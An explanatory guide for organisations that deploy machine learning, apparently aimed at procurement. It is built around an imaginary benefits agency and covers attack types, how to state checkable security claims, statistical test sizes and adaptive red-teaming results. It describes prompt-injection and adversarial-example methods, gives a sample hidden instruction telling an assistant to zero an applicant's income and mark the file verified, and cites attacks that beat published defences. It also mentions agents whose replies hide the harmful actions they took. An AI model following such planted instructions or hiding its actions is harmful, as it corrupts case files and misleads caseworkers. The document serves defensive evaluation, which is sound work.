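# Security and Privacy Evidence to Demand Before Deploying Machine Learning

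## What can go wrong, and what kinds of evidence exist

Machine learning produces software by fitting a formula to examples instead of having a programmer write the rules. Banks, hospitals and governments use it to sort images, score risks and read text. It also has weaknesses that ordinary software lacks. Outsiders can craft inputs that produce wrong answers, tamper with the examples, or recover personal data from the finished system. Before deployment, the adopter, the organisation that buys or deploys the system, must decide whether the evidence that it resists these attacks is good enough. This is awkward because most of the evidence comes from the vendor, the organisation that built or supplies the system.

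### Why nobody can read a model's behaviour off its code

A model is a formula with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. To train one, a vendor gathers examples with the right answers attached, such as scans of passports that staff have labelled genuine or forged. The training program runs a batch of examples through the formula, measures the error, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that makes the error smaller:

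w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w

Here L is the error on the batch, ∂L/∂w is the rate at which that error changes with the weight w, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this many thousands of times. Training a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, follows the same procedure, with a passage of text as the example and the next word as the right answer. The vendor then measures accuracy on examples it kept out of training, usually freezes the weights, and deploys the model on inputs nobody has labelled.

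In a conventional program that rejects expired passports, a reviewer can find the line that compares the expiry date with today's date, read it and test both outcomes. A model's code consists mostly of instructions to multiply and add. Much the same code will flag forged passports or sort photographs of cats, depending on the weights, of which even a modest text model has hundreds of millions. This undermines coverage, a standard measure of software testing that gives the share of a program's lines the tests have run. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) points out that a single prediction runs nearly all of a model's lines, so full coverage gives almost no information about the model's logic.

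Papernot also observes that training assumes future inputs will resemble the training examples. Attackers deliberately supply inputs that violate this assumption. A model with two possible answers must give one of them for any input, even one unrelated to both. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers, warns that engineers often cannot patch these flaws as they would ordinary software.

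### A benefits agency buys two systems

Suppose a benefits agency buys an image classifier that flags forged identity documents. The vendor trained it on the records of 200,000 real applicants. The classifier checks 2,000 documents a day, of which 20 are forgeries. The agency also buys a language model assistant that reads the 25,000 letters applicants send each day and can update their case files.

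The agency and its figures are imaginary, but a real agency handles a comparable volume of post. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs tools that read about 25,000 scanned letters a day, sort them by subject and pick out people who may need urgent help, according to its November 2025 transparency record, *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner*. Those tools only attach labels and produce lists for staff, and they play no part in decisions about entitlement. The imaginary agency's assistant can also write to case files, which gives an attacker much more to gain.

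The most likely attacker is an applicant. In *Security and Privacy Considerations for Machine Learning Models*, Sehatbakhsh, Daw and colleagues (2020) treat the user as the adversary in government systems, and a benefits office cannot choose its users. Forgery also takes little skill. In *From Forgeries to Foundation Models*, Das, C and Ramachandra (2026) describe an underground site that sold more than 10,000 AI-generated passports and driving licences for about $15 each before its operator pleaded guilty. They also tested publicly available detection models on synthetic identity cards of an unfamiliar kind, and even the best model accepted more than 25% of the fakes as genuine. At that rate, the agency would accept at least five forgeries a day, even if nobody tried to deceive its classifier in particular.

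### Five attacks

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, often slightly, so that the model gets it wrong. The attacker uses the same calculations as training, but holds the weights fixed and computes how the error changes with each pixel of the image. Lohn did this to a photograph of a university building that a common image classifier had labelled a castle with 85.8% confidence. After changes that a person would struggle to notice, the classifier labelled it a triceratops with 99.9% confidence.

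The method also works on documents. In *Counterfeit Answers*, Pintore, Pintor and colleagues (2025) altered images of invoices so that two document-reading models gave answers of the attacker's choosing. The changes were either spread faintly over the whole page or confined to a patch that could pass for a stamp or logo. Their threat model (a statement of an attacker's goals, knowledge, resources and ability to make changes) assumed that the attacker had the model's weights and knew which question the system would ask. Alterations made for one set of questions did not work on others. An applicant would rarely have the weights, but Papernot noted that attackers can send a hidden model many queries, train a copy on its answers and attack the copy, and that what fools the copy often fools the original. An attacker targeting the agency would add a fine speckle to a forged passport so that the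 classifier marks it as genuine.

In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in material that a language model reads, and the model follows them. The attacker doesn't need to calculate anything. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of attacks published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, explains that the attack is possible because language models receive instructions and data through the same channel. For example, an applicant might write to report a change of address and add, in type too pale for a caseworker to notice, an instruction to record her income as zero and mark the file as verified. A more harmful letter might tell the assistant to copy another claimant's details into its reply.

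*Data poisoning* is tampering with training data to change how the trained model behaves. Suppose the agency sends the documents it has accepted back to the vendor, which retrains the classifier on them every few months. A fraud ring files a batch of honest applications with real identity cards, each with the same small mark in one corner. The cards pass and enter the training set as genuine. If the classifier comes to treat the mark as a sign of authenticity, the ring can put it on forgeries. Lohn describes the same technique against antivirus software, where the attacker first distributes harmless code that resembles the malware to come. Sehatbakhsh and colleagues exclude poisoning because a citizen encounters only a finished model. That reasoning holds while the weights stay frozen, but not when an agency retrains on incoming applications, because applicants then contribute to the training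 set.

The two remaining attacks expose information about the people in the data. *Membership inference* works out whether a given record was in the training set. Training reduces a model's error on the examples it uses, so the model tends to be more confident about those than about similar ones it wasn't trained on. The simplest version that Vassilev and colleagues describe guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the model's error on it falls below a fixed threshold. Membership alone can reveal something private. Everyone in the agency's training set applied for benefits, so a man with a scan of his former wife's identity card might use the classifier to learn that she had applied. Deleting the scans after training would not stop him, because the information leaks through the model's weights.

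In *training data extraction*, an attacker gets a text-generating model to reproduce passages from its training data. If the vendor further trained the assistant on past letters, someone who typed the opening of one might receive the rest, including the telephone number and diagnosis. Vassilev and colleagues report that extraction works better the more the attacker already knows, and that larger models are more prone to it. Leaks from the case files that the assistant can open while it works are a separate problem, which protecting the training data does not prevent.

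### Four kinds of evidence

A vendor who says its system resists these attacks might offer a proof, a statistical bound from sampling, the results of attempted attacks, or documentation of how it built the system. These support very different conclusions, though people tend to call them all "evidence" without distinguishing them.

A proof gives a guarantee, a claim that holds for every case within stated assumptions. A vendor might prove that changing each pixel by up to two brightness levels would not alter the classifier's answer on any of 1,000 test scans. This holds against any attacker, but only for those scans and changes of that size. *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) identifies both limits. Nobody can list in advance all the genuine inputs around which a model should give a steady answer, and the small range of changes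 that a proof covers around each input is somewhat arbitrary. Swapping the photograph on a passport, for example, changes the scan by more than the vendor's proof covers. For many attacks, no proof is available. Vassilev and colleagues write that most defences are empirical, meaning that people adopt them because they appear to work.

Sampling supports a weaker claim about a wider range of cases. Suppose the agency draws 3,000 letters at random from last year's post, and staff who check the assistant's handling of each find no mistakes. If the true error rate were p, the chance of finding none would be (1 − p)^3000, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 0.1%. The agency can then be 95% confident that the assistant mishandles at most one letter in 1,000, or 25 a day. But this applies only to letters like those in the sample, and attackers choose their wording deliberately. An applicant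 who finds wording that works can reuse it and share it with others.

Ordinary performance figures also don't measure how well a tool works against people trying to fool it. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reports that a tool that scans benefit claimants' online messages catches 79.7% of the risky ones, and that about 15 in every 100 messages it flags are truly risky. Those figures help a manager decide how many staff to assign, but they don't show whether a claimant could fool the tool.

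Trying attacks on a system addresses the threat from attackers directly. One success shows that the system can fail in that way, but a run of failures shows only that those attacks, with that much time and skill behind them, did not work. In Goodfellow and Papernot's terms, testing gives a lower bound on failures, while security needs an upper bound. Success rates also mislead readers who are used to error rates. If testers send the assistant 500 letters with hidden instructions and ten work, the attack success rate is 2%, but a real attacker who learns which ten work will use only those. Vassilev and colleagues argue that such tests can still close off many routes and make attacks take more effort than most attackers will spend. For a benefits office facing petty fraud, that may be most of what matters.

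Process documentation records where the data came from, who reviewed the system and what they signed off. In a typical example, DWP states that its security risk team reviewed the letter-scanning service and found no vulnerabilities, but it does not list the attacks the team tried, if any. For accuracy, DWP tested at least 15 synthetic documents per theme, along with public examples and two redacted real letters, and reports no failures. Even if 15 synthetic documents were a random sample of real post, finding no failures among them would rule out only error rates above about 18%. DWP also had staff check the outputs daily once the tool was running, which is stronger evidence. Documents like these show that someone responsible reviewed the system, and they give an investigator somewhere to start, but they are at best indirect evidence of whether the system resists attack.

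Other papers classify evidence differently. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) has seven categories, including expert judgement and operational records. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) has four, and calls an obligation "discharged" only if it has been met with a proof. Any other obligation is "satisfied with stated evidence", a distinction that adopters could usefully copy. Ranking the kinds of evidence and asking for only the best would be a mistake, though. *Privacy Foundations for Multi-Institutional Scientific Artificial Intelligence* (2026) treats its six classes as complementary, because a proof still needs operational records to show that the deployed system matches its assumptions, and an attack can expose a violation that the proof left out.

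### Where the demand comes from

In an October 2018 keynote that became *A Marauder's Map*, Papernot, then at Google, argued that the field should move from testing to verification, and that it first had to specify its security and privacy policies precisely. He pointed to cryptography, which he said made much of its progress after researchers formally defined what an adversary wants and can do. Privacy already had a formal definition in differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a training process produces. For security he could offer only an informal goal, that a model should do its intended task correctly and do nothing else, and nobody knew how to state that unambiguously.

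*SoK: Machine Learning Governance* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) describes who owes evidence to whom. Model owners make claims about the risks they have controlled, users want to be able to trust those claims, and regulators audit them. The paper distinguishes trust, an often vague belief that a system is secure, from assurance, which is confidence based on evidence that the system meets stated requirements. At the time, owners mostly based their claims on inspecting the finished model. The paper argues that they should also collect evidence during training, such as logs of the data used and of how the weights changed.

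If the vendor of the agency's classifier kept no such records, the agency can still attack the finished model and sample its answers. To get much of the other evidence, it would have to ask the vendor to retrain the model.

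## Turning "secure" and "private" into claims that can be checked

Suppose the agency's invitation to tender asks for a classifier that is "robust against fraud" and an assistant that is "secure and protects claimants' privacy". Every bidder can agree to this, because no test result could prove them wrong. Before it asks for evidence, the agency has to replace these words with claims that a test or a proof could refute.

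### What the word "robust" leaves open

The law offers little help in wording these claims. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but it gives no parameters, metrics or thresholds, as Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness*. Legislators left those to technical standards. The only international standard on robustness that the EU had adopted by then describes it as the ability to maintain performance under any circumstances, which no system could do and no finite set of tests could check.

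Tamponi and colleagues argue that anyone who claims robustness has to say which aspect of performance should stay stable ("robustness of what") and which changes it should withstand ("robustness to what"). They compare two published studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers ran six kinds of adversarial attack, each at three strengths, against a model that recognises kidney cancer in tissue slides. In the other, researchers trained a model to spot signs of tuberculosis on chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. Both studies count as tests of robustness and compared the same accuracy measure before and after the change, but the X-ray study gives a hospital no information about deliberate tampering.

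They propose layers of standards as a remedy. General standards would define the terms, standards for each domain would list the disturbances that matter there, and a shared repository would collect tests and providers' experience. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre prefers a small number of requirements for all sectors, with sector-specific ones only where strictly necessary. Tamponi and colleagues doubt that such requirements can be both general and precise, and their two medical cases support that doubt. Even with a detailed catalogue of tests, someone would still have to decide how many failures are acceptable. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), published a year later, includes a legal conformity checklist that lists this only as a question, namely which numerical threshold corresponds to the appropriate level of robustness.

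### The six parts of a claim

A checkable claim specifies a property, a threat model, a metric, a threshold, a level of confidence and a scope of inputs. If the agency leaves one out, the vendor can fill it in after seeing the results. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) similarly has developers begin an evaluation of safeguards against misuse by stating the requirements they are aiming for.

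The *property* is the outcome the agency wants to rule out, and it should describe the harm instead of the attack technique. If the property is "resists adversarial examples," a vendor could ignore a forger who prints a better passport. "Does not accept a forged document as genuine" covers both attacks.

For the *threat model*, the agency can borrow from the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies automated document checks. A draft update to its rules, *Document Authenticity Verification Requirements* (2026), sorts forgeries into four levels. At level A, someone glues a new photograph over the old one. At level B, a forger edits the document with professional software, and at level C, an expert imitates its security features. Level D covers state-sponsored forgers and large criminal organisations. Laboratories test only levels A to C, so a buyer can see that the certificate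 does not cover level D.

A threat model should also state how many times the attacker can try. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, studied this for AI agents attempting dangerous multi-step tasks. Suppose a task has four steps and the agent fails all ten tests of each step. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, we can be 97.5% confident that its chance of completing the whole task is at most 1% for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the same bound holds for only ten attempts. An applicant who probes the assistant by post is closer to the second case, because she keeps whatever she learned from each failed letter.

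The *metric* has to define what is being counted, and out of what total. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early version of its chatbot. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and found a response more harmful than a standard refusal on 4 of the prompts, but the report does not give the number of harmful responses among all 1,640. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that sometimes produce harm, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is what users encounter. The agency's assistant may also handle the same letter differently each time, so the agency has to state whether one bad result in five counts as a failure.

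The *threshold* is the worst result the agency will accept. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a rule for setting one when the law supplies no number:

required success rate = max(floor, vendor's claimed rate − tolerated drop)

Suppose the vendor's documentation claims that the classifier catches 97% of forgeries, and the agency will tolerate a drop of two percentage points, to 95%. For a floor, the agency can use advice from the US Department of Homeland Security, which tested 12 document-checking systems and recommended choosing ones with error rates below 10%, according to the trade publication Biometric Update. That puts the floor at 90%, so the agency requires the higher figure, 95%. At that rate the classifier would miss one of the 20 forgeries that arrive each day. The agency still has to use judgement under this rule, but that judgement is now on record.

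*Confidence* describes the test, not the system. At 95% confidence, a system whose true failure rate is at or above the threshold would pass no more than 5% of the time. The FIDO draft reasonably requires the upper end of a 95% confidence interval to fall below 10%, but its method for calculating the interval is flawed. The laboratory uses the observed error rate and its variance, which are both zero if the system makes no mistakes. The upper end is then zero too, even if the laboratory tested only ten documents. For ten documents and no mistakes, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 26%.

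Finally, the *scope* defines which inputs the claim covers. Under the FIDO draft, a vendor lists every document type by country, kind and revision. The laboratory then gathers at least ten genuine and ten fraudulent images of each type, which the vendor does not see before the test.

For the agency's two systems, the complete claims could look like this:

| Part | Forged-document classifier | Letter assistant |
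|---|---|---|
| Property | Does not accept a forged document as genuine | Does not change a case file, or reveal another claimant's details, because of instructions in a letter |
| Threat model | An applicant with a forgery of level A, B or C, three attempts and no access to the weights | An applicant who can put any text in a letter, sends at most ten letters and has no access to the weights |
| Metric | Share of forgeries accepted within three attempts; share of genuine documents rejected | Share of attack letters that cause either outcome, each letter processed once |
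| Threshold | Below 5% of forgeries; below 1% of genuine documents | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| Confidence | 95% for each limit | 95% |
| Scope | Scans and phone photographs of the passports, identity cards and driving licences on the agency's list | Scanned letters in English, with attacks drawn at random from a collection the vendor has not seen |

The classifier needs the second limit because a system that rejected every document would meet the first. The FIDO draft also sets this limit at 10%, and describes its figures as examples that need further discussion. At 10%, the agency would wrongly flag 198 of the 1,980 honest applicants whose documents it checks each day, compared with about 20 at 1%.

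The agency also needs a claim about the 200,000 people whose records trained the classifier. This claim would have the same six parts, but differential privacy already provides a metric for it.

### What else an audit has to cover

Even a precise claim leaves an auditor with questions about access, components and timing. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, tried to list everything that a framework for auditing the robustness of any AI system should accommodate. They searched three research databases and Google Scholar, screened 2,890 records, kept 74 studies and condensed them into 43 requirements. They then invited 1,720 people found through GitHub and LinkedIn to rate each requirement on a five-point scale. The 128 usable responses contained 5,504 ratings, 81% of them "agree" or "strongly agree". Two respondents noticed that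 the list didn't adequately cover bought-in models, data and services, so the researchers added a 44th requirement.

That level of agreement is weak evidence. Few practitioners would object to checking test data for errors, more than nine in ten of those invited did not reply, and the researchers have not yet tried the list in a real audit. The list is more useful for finding gaps. It requires the audit to define the boundary of the system, so the agency would need to establish whether the claim covers only the classifier or also the software that crops and compresses applicants' photographs beforehand. Auditors must also record how robustness affects other properties, for example when a stricter classifier rejects genuine documents. The list also requires a new assessment when the data, the model, the users or the attacks change. The vendor retrains the agency's classifier every few months,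 so each claim about it should name a version and lapse when the next one arrives.

### How many tests a failure rate needs

The assistant's claim sets a limit of 1 in 1,000. Reversing the calculation used for the agency's clean sample of 3,000 letters gives the number of tests that could support that claim.

If a share p of attack letters succeed, n independent test letters all fail with probability (1 − p)^n. The agency wants a system with a failure rate of p to pass by luck at most 5% of the time:

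(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≤ ln(0.05). Since ln(1 − p) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, so the agency needs 2,995 letters without a failure. For 1 in 10,000 it needs 29,956. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3/p. Kaur gets the same figures and uses them to assess eight widely used safety test sets. The largest has 2,100 prompts, so a clean result on any one of them does not show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

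These numbers assume that no test fails. *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 tests with no failures, or 77 with one. For the assistant, one failure raises the requirement from 2,995 letters to 4,742. *CORE-RL* suggests starting small and testing more only if early results look promising, which saves money but can make the test easier to pass. Suppose the vendor plans 2,995 letters, sees one failure, and then adds letters until it reaches 4,742. An assistant that fails 1 time in 1,000 now has two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues warn that a rule chosen after seeing results needs its own calculation. The agency should therefore fix the number of tests and the number of failures it will allow before testing starts.

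Small tests can also be unfair to vendors. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier accepts fewer than 5% of forgeries, the agency could test it on 59 forgeries and allow no mistakes. But a classifier that catches 97% of forgeries, as the vendor claims, would pass only about one time in six. If the agency instead uses 1,000 forgeries and allows up to 38 mistakes, it keeps the same confidence, and that classifier passes more than nine times in ten.

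The independence assumption often doesn't hold as well. People who write test attacks usually start from a few templates and vary the wording, so if one version fails, the others from that template probably will too. Kaur applies a standard correction, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tests in each family and ρ is the correlation within a family. With 25 letters per template and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the agency would need roughly 10,000 letters to learn as much as from 2,995 unrelated ones.

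Sampling becomes impractical for very rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion takes about three billion runs without a failure. The agency receives 25,000 letters a day, so collecting that many would take more than 300 years. According to the same paper, if a proof covers all but a tenth of the inputs, testers can sample only from that tenth and need only a tenth as many tests.

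### A proposal to certify failure rates

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want regulators to require statistical bounds of this kind as a condition of deployment. A public authority would first set an acceptable failure probability and the range of input variation the system must tolerate. They compare the failure probability to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some accidents will still happen. Engineers cannot derive such a number, so Levy and Perl would not leave it to developers. *Governance-as-Code* instead lets the deployer declare the number, as long as they justify it and it clears a floor. A public authority is less likely than a deployer to choose a threshold because a particular product meets it. But Levy and Perl acknowledge that no major jurisdiction has set one, so for now the agency has to choose its own threshold, and it should publish it before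 the bids arrive.

Once the authority has set the two numbers, the developer draws inputs at random from one category, such as genuine passports. For each input, software makes many randomly altered copies within the permitted range, runs them through the model, and records the highest confidence the model gives to any wrong answer. If these scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a mathematical transformation, the software can calculate the chance that a random alteration would push the model's confidence in a wrong answer over the limit. It then averages the results across all the inputs and adds a margin for sampling error to get an upper bound on the failure rate. The developer gets a certificate if that bound is no higher than the failure rate the authority allows. Outsiders can repeat the test without seeing the weights, provided the system reports its confidence scores.

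Levy and Perl cite a comparison on small aircraft collision-avoidance networks, where exact answers are available. The statistical estimates came within 1% of those answers and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. The formal guarantee holds only if the scores follow a bell curve, and they often failed the check for one when researchers introduced random typing errors into text for language models. Even so, the estimates stayed within 0.2 percentage points of the truth. Levy and Perl's own case study, of a car's emergency braking system, illustrates the procedure and does not certify a real product.

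The margin for sampling error is also very cautious because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any scores between 0 and 1. At 1 in 1,000 and 95% confidence, it would require about 1.5 million sampled inputs even if every one scored perfectly, compared with 2,995 for a simple count of passes and failures. Levy and Perl concede that developers might have to retrain or abandon systems that are in fact safe enough.

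### Why the bound does not cover an attacker

Levy and Perl exclude malicious attacks from their certificate, and the sampling calculation has the same limit. Both assume that future inputs will resemble the test inputs. Suppose the assistant follows any instruction in the reference line of a letter, and only one in a million attack letters in the test collection has an instruction there. A random sample of 2,995 letters would miss the flaw 99.7% of the time. The bound would be correct for letters drawn from that collection, but an applicant who discovered the flaw would succeed with every letter she sent.

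Kaur points out more generally that a clean test result sets no upper limit on failures in use without an assumption linking the test inputs to the real ones. Drawing test inputs from real traffic helps with ordinary errors, since the agency can sample last year's honest letters, but it has no equivalent supply of next year's attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic, and considers building one more urgent than enlarging the existing test sets.

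The assistant's limit of ten letters has a similar weakness. At 1 in 1,000 per letter, an applicant who sends ten has about a 1% chance of succeeding at least once. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues explain that this calculation is valid if the chance stays below 1 in 1,000 at every attempt, whatever happened in the earlier ones. Testing each letter separately does not check that condition, and an applicant who uses the agency's replies to rewrite her next letter is trying to raise her chance above that limit.

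## Testing with attackers who adapt

To find out how much an applicant could gain by rewriting her letters, the agency needs people to try it, which security specialists call red teaming. The vendor will probably offer something cheaper, the assistant's score on a published list of attacks replayed by a program. The two methods can give very different results for the same system.

### What a fixed list misses

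*BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven AI agents, language models that act through tools such as a web browser, against both fixed and adaptive attacks. Each of the 1,024 tasks had an attacker's instruction planted in the material the agent would read. The original instructions succeeded on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the agent. When the researchers revised them in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task, success rose to between 31% and 95%.

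The ranking also changed. On the fixed list, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate, 0.49%, compared with 2.05% for Anthropic's Sonnet 5. Against revised attacks, GPT-5.5 failed on 65% of tasks and Sonnet 5 on 31%. A buyer who used the fixed list to choose between the two would have picked the one more vulnerable to revised attacks.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, found the same gap in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tested 12 published defences for language models, some against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to make a model break its maker's rules. The team used adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence they have to beat. None of the 12 defences held. The designers of most had reported attack success rates near zero, but the adaptive attacks succeeded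 more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. The team also ran an online contest with over 500 participants, who succeeded in every scenario. On a subset used to compare people with an automated search, the people collectively succeeded every time and the search succeeded 69% of the time.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be beaten at all, so their success rates don't predict how often an attacker with few resources would succeed. They also kept each defence's original test, so the rates can't be used to rank the 12 defences. The rates do show that a near-zero score on a fixed list of attacks is a poor guide to how a defence will fare against an attacker who adapts to it.

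Faulty lists can also make a system look worse than it is. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) examined a widely used test that forced the attacker's tools into the agent's selection and counted any use of them as a successful attack. When the agent could choose its own tools, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.25%.

Fixed lists of attacks are still useful for repeat checks. *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies identical attacks to every defence because a comparison means little if one defence faced a stronger attack than another. The agency could replay one list after each update to catch a version that has become worse at resisting known attacks, but it shouldn't use the list to choose a vendor.

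### Escalating in stages

Adaptive testing takes more work than replaying a list of attacks, so Bhagwatkar and colleagues proposed a protocol that reserves the more laborious tests for targets that withstand the easier ones. In stage 1, testers replay known attacks. In stage 2, they try seven prepared templates that rely on deception instead of the familiar wording that filters look for. In stage 3, a language model given details of how the defence works revises each attack over ten rounds, using the defence's responses and examples of past successes and failures.

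They tried this on two defences, PromptArmor and their own Sanitizer, which screen incoming material before an agent acts on it. The test used a simulated workplace messaging system. On the wider set of tests that includes this one, attacks had succeeded 0.47% of the time against PromptArmor, according to its designers, and 0% of the time against the Sanitizer.

| Defence | Stage 1 | Added by stage 2 | Added by stage 3 | Total breached |
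|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptArmor | 8.0% | 64.0% | 3.5% | 75.5% |
| Sanitizer | 0.0% | 12.5% | 17.5% | 30.0% |

The breakdown by stage shows how much skill an attacker needs. Ready-made templates were enough to beat PromptArmor, while more than half of the successes against the Sanitizer needed an attacker who knew the defence and kept revising the attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reasonably call the Sanitizer comparatively robust, but 30% is far above the agency's limit of 1 in 1,000. They also tested their own product in one simulated setting, with only ten rounds of revision, so a determined outsider might succeed more often.

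### Writing the testers' brief

The testers start from the agency's existing threat model for the assistant, but they also need a description of the defences, which most applicants lack. They need it because they have only weeks to work out how the assistant behaves, while real attackers have years and can share what they learn. *AttriGuard* (2026) gives an example of a threat model that includes this knowledge. Its attacker gets a description of the defence and a summary of which actions it blocked, cannot see inside the model, and has 200 tries per case.

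The threat model's limit of ten letters applies only to letters sent to the agency. If the vendor built the assistant on a model that anyone can rent, an applicant can test letters on that model for as long as she likes and send only her best ten. The brief should therefore let testers practise on a copy before the counted attempts begin.

The evidence also has to specify how strong the testers' tools are. At Google DeepMind, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of attacker strength in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*. They built 100 scenarios in which the attacker tried to make an agent take a harmless but irrelevant action, so the agent could not pass by recognising something dangerous. Sixteen AI attackers, working in eight teams and sharing notes, had a combined 320 tries per scenario. The target was Gemini 4 Argon, one of Google's newest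 models, with the protections outside the model switched off. When weaker Gemini models played the attackers, Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for the first 150 tries. When Argon itself played the attackers, it resisted in 87 scenarios for 150 tries and in only 66 for all 320. Three open-weight models, which anyone can download, each resisted in only one scenario for all 320 tries.

A clean report from testers using last year's tools is therefore weak evidence of security against an attacker using newer ones. Kurakin and colleagues also note that attacks collected from human contestants now succeed less than 1% of the time on recent Gemini models. That doesn't show that people are now worse attackers than automated methods, because the old attacks were replayed as a fixed list. For the assistant, the agency should pay for both human and automated attackers. The classifier is a simpler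 case, since Nasr and colleagues observe that programs needing little computation break defences for image models far more effectively than people can.

Testers should report their budget together with how the attack success rate grew as they used it. *AutoDojo* (2026) found that an automated attacker succeeded 26.0% of the time after two rounds of revision and 30.8% after twelve. The success rate had stopped rising by the sixth round in banking and messaging tasks, but most of the gains in travel tasks came after that round. If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the final figure mostly reflects the size of the budget.

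### Defining success and keeping the records

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models across 41 scenarios. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if a program confirmed that the agent had taken the harmful action and a language model judged that the agent's reply to its user gave no sign of it. The agency should count every altered case file, but it should report separately the changes that the agent's reply doesn't reveal, because caseworkers are unlikely to catch those.

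Their log also shows how much a success rate depends on its denominator. The contestants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 of them for judging, and succeeded 8,648 times, a success rate of 3.2% per attempt or 12.8% per submission. Dziemian and colleagues used the per-attempt rate, which ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across individual models. A vendor could quote either rate, so the agency needs the whole log. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that studies often define success rates ambiguously, and that nobody can resolve the ambiguity afterwards unless the testers kept detailed logs.

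Automatic judges add errors of their own. Chouldechova and colleagues give the expected result as

measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly calls successes. Suppose the assistant's true rate is 0.1%, and the judge catches 90% of successes but misreads 1% of failures. The measured rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times too high. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand, which removes this error but doesn't find the successes that a judge missed. The agency can avoid much of the problem by comparing each case file before and after the letter arrives. For leaks in replies, someone should also reread a sample of the attempts that the judge marked as failures.

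Testers should also run honest letters through the assistant, because defenses can disrupt ordinary work. The classifier has a limit on rejecting genuine documents for the same reason. With one model, the Sanitizer cut the share of ordinary tasks completed from 83% to 74% when there was no attack.

### Why attempts per target matter

Suppose a report gives the assistant's attack success rate as 1%. If each attempt on a target has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is

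1 − (1 − p)^K

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 0.01, the chance of at least one success in K = 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Over the ten letters in the agency's threat model, it is 9.6%. A 1% success rate per attempt could therefore mean a small risk or a likely breach, depending on how often an attacker can try.

Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison in which two jailbreak methods got unequal numbers of tries. Its researchers reported an 89% success rate for their own method and 31% for a rival, but they took the best of 392 responses per request for theirs and only one response for the rival. An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent tries.

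Real attempts are rarely independent, so the agency can't use the formula to convert the success rate for one number of attempts into the rate for another. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the security firm Gray Swan found that strong attacks on that Anthropic model succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. The formula would predict 38% with ten and 99% with 100. The actual rates are probably lower because some targets are breached quickly and others hardly ever are. In an extreme case, a 1% rate could mean that one target in 100 is always breached and the rest never are, so 100 attempts per target would still breach only 1% of them. If each attempt on any target instead had an independent 1% chance of success, 100 attempts per target would breach 63%.

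Telling these cases apart requires measuring attack success at each number of attempts. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) calls this measure Success@N, the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds. Such figures now exist for many commercial models. Schneier (2026) quotes a July comparison in *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, and VentureBeat reported results Anthropic published in February for Opus 4.6.

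| System | Attempts | Attacker succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
| The same, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
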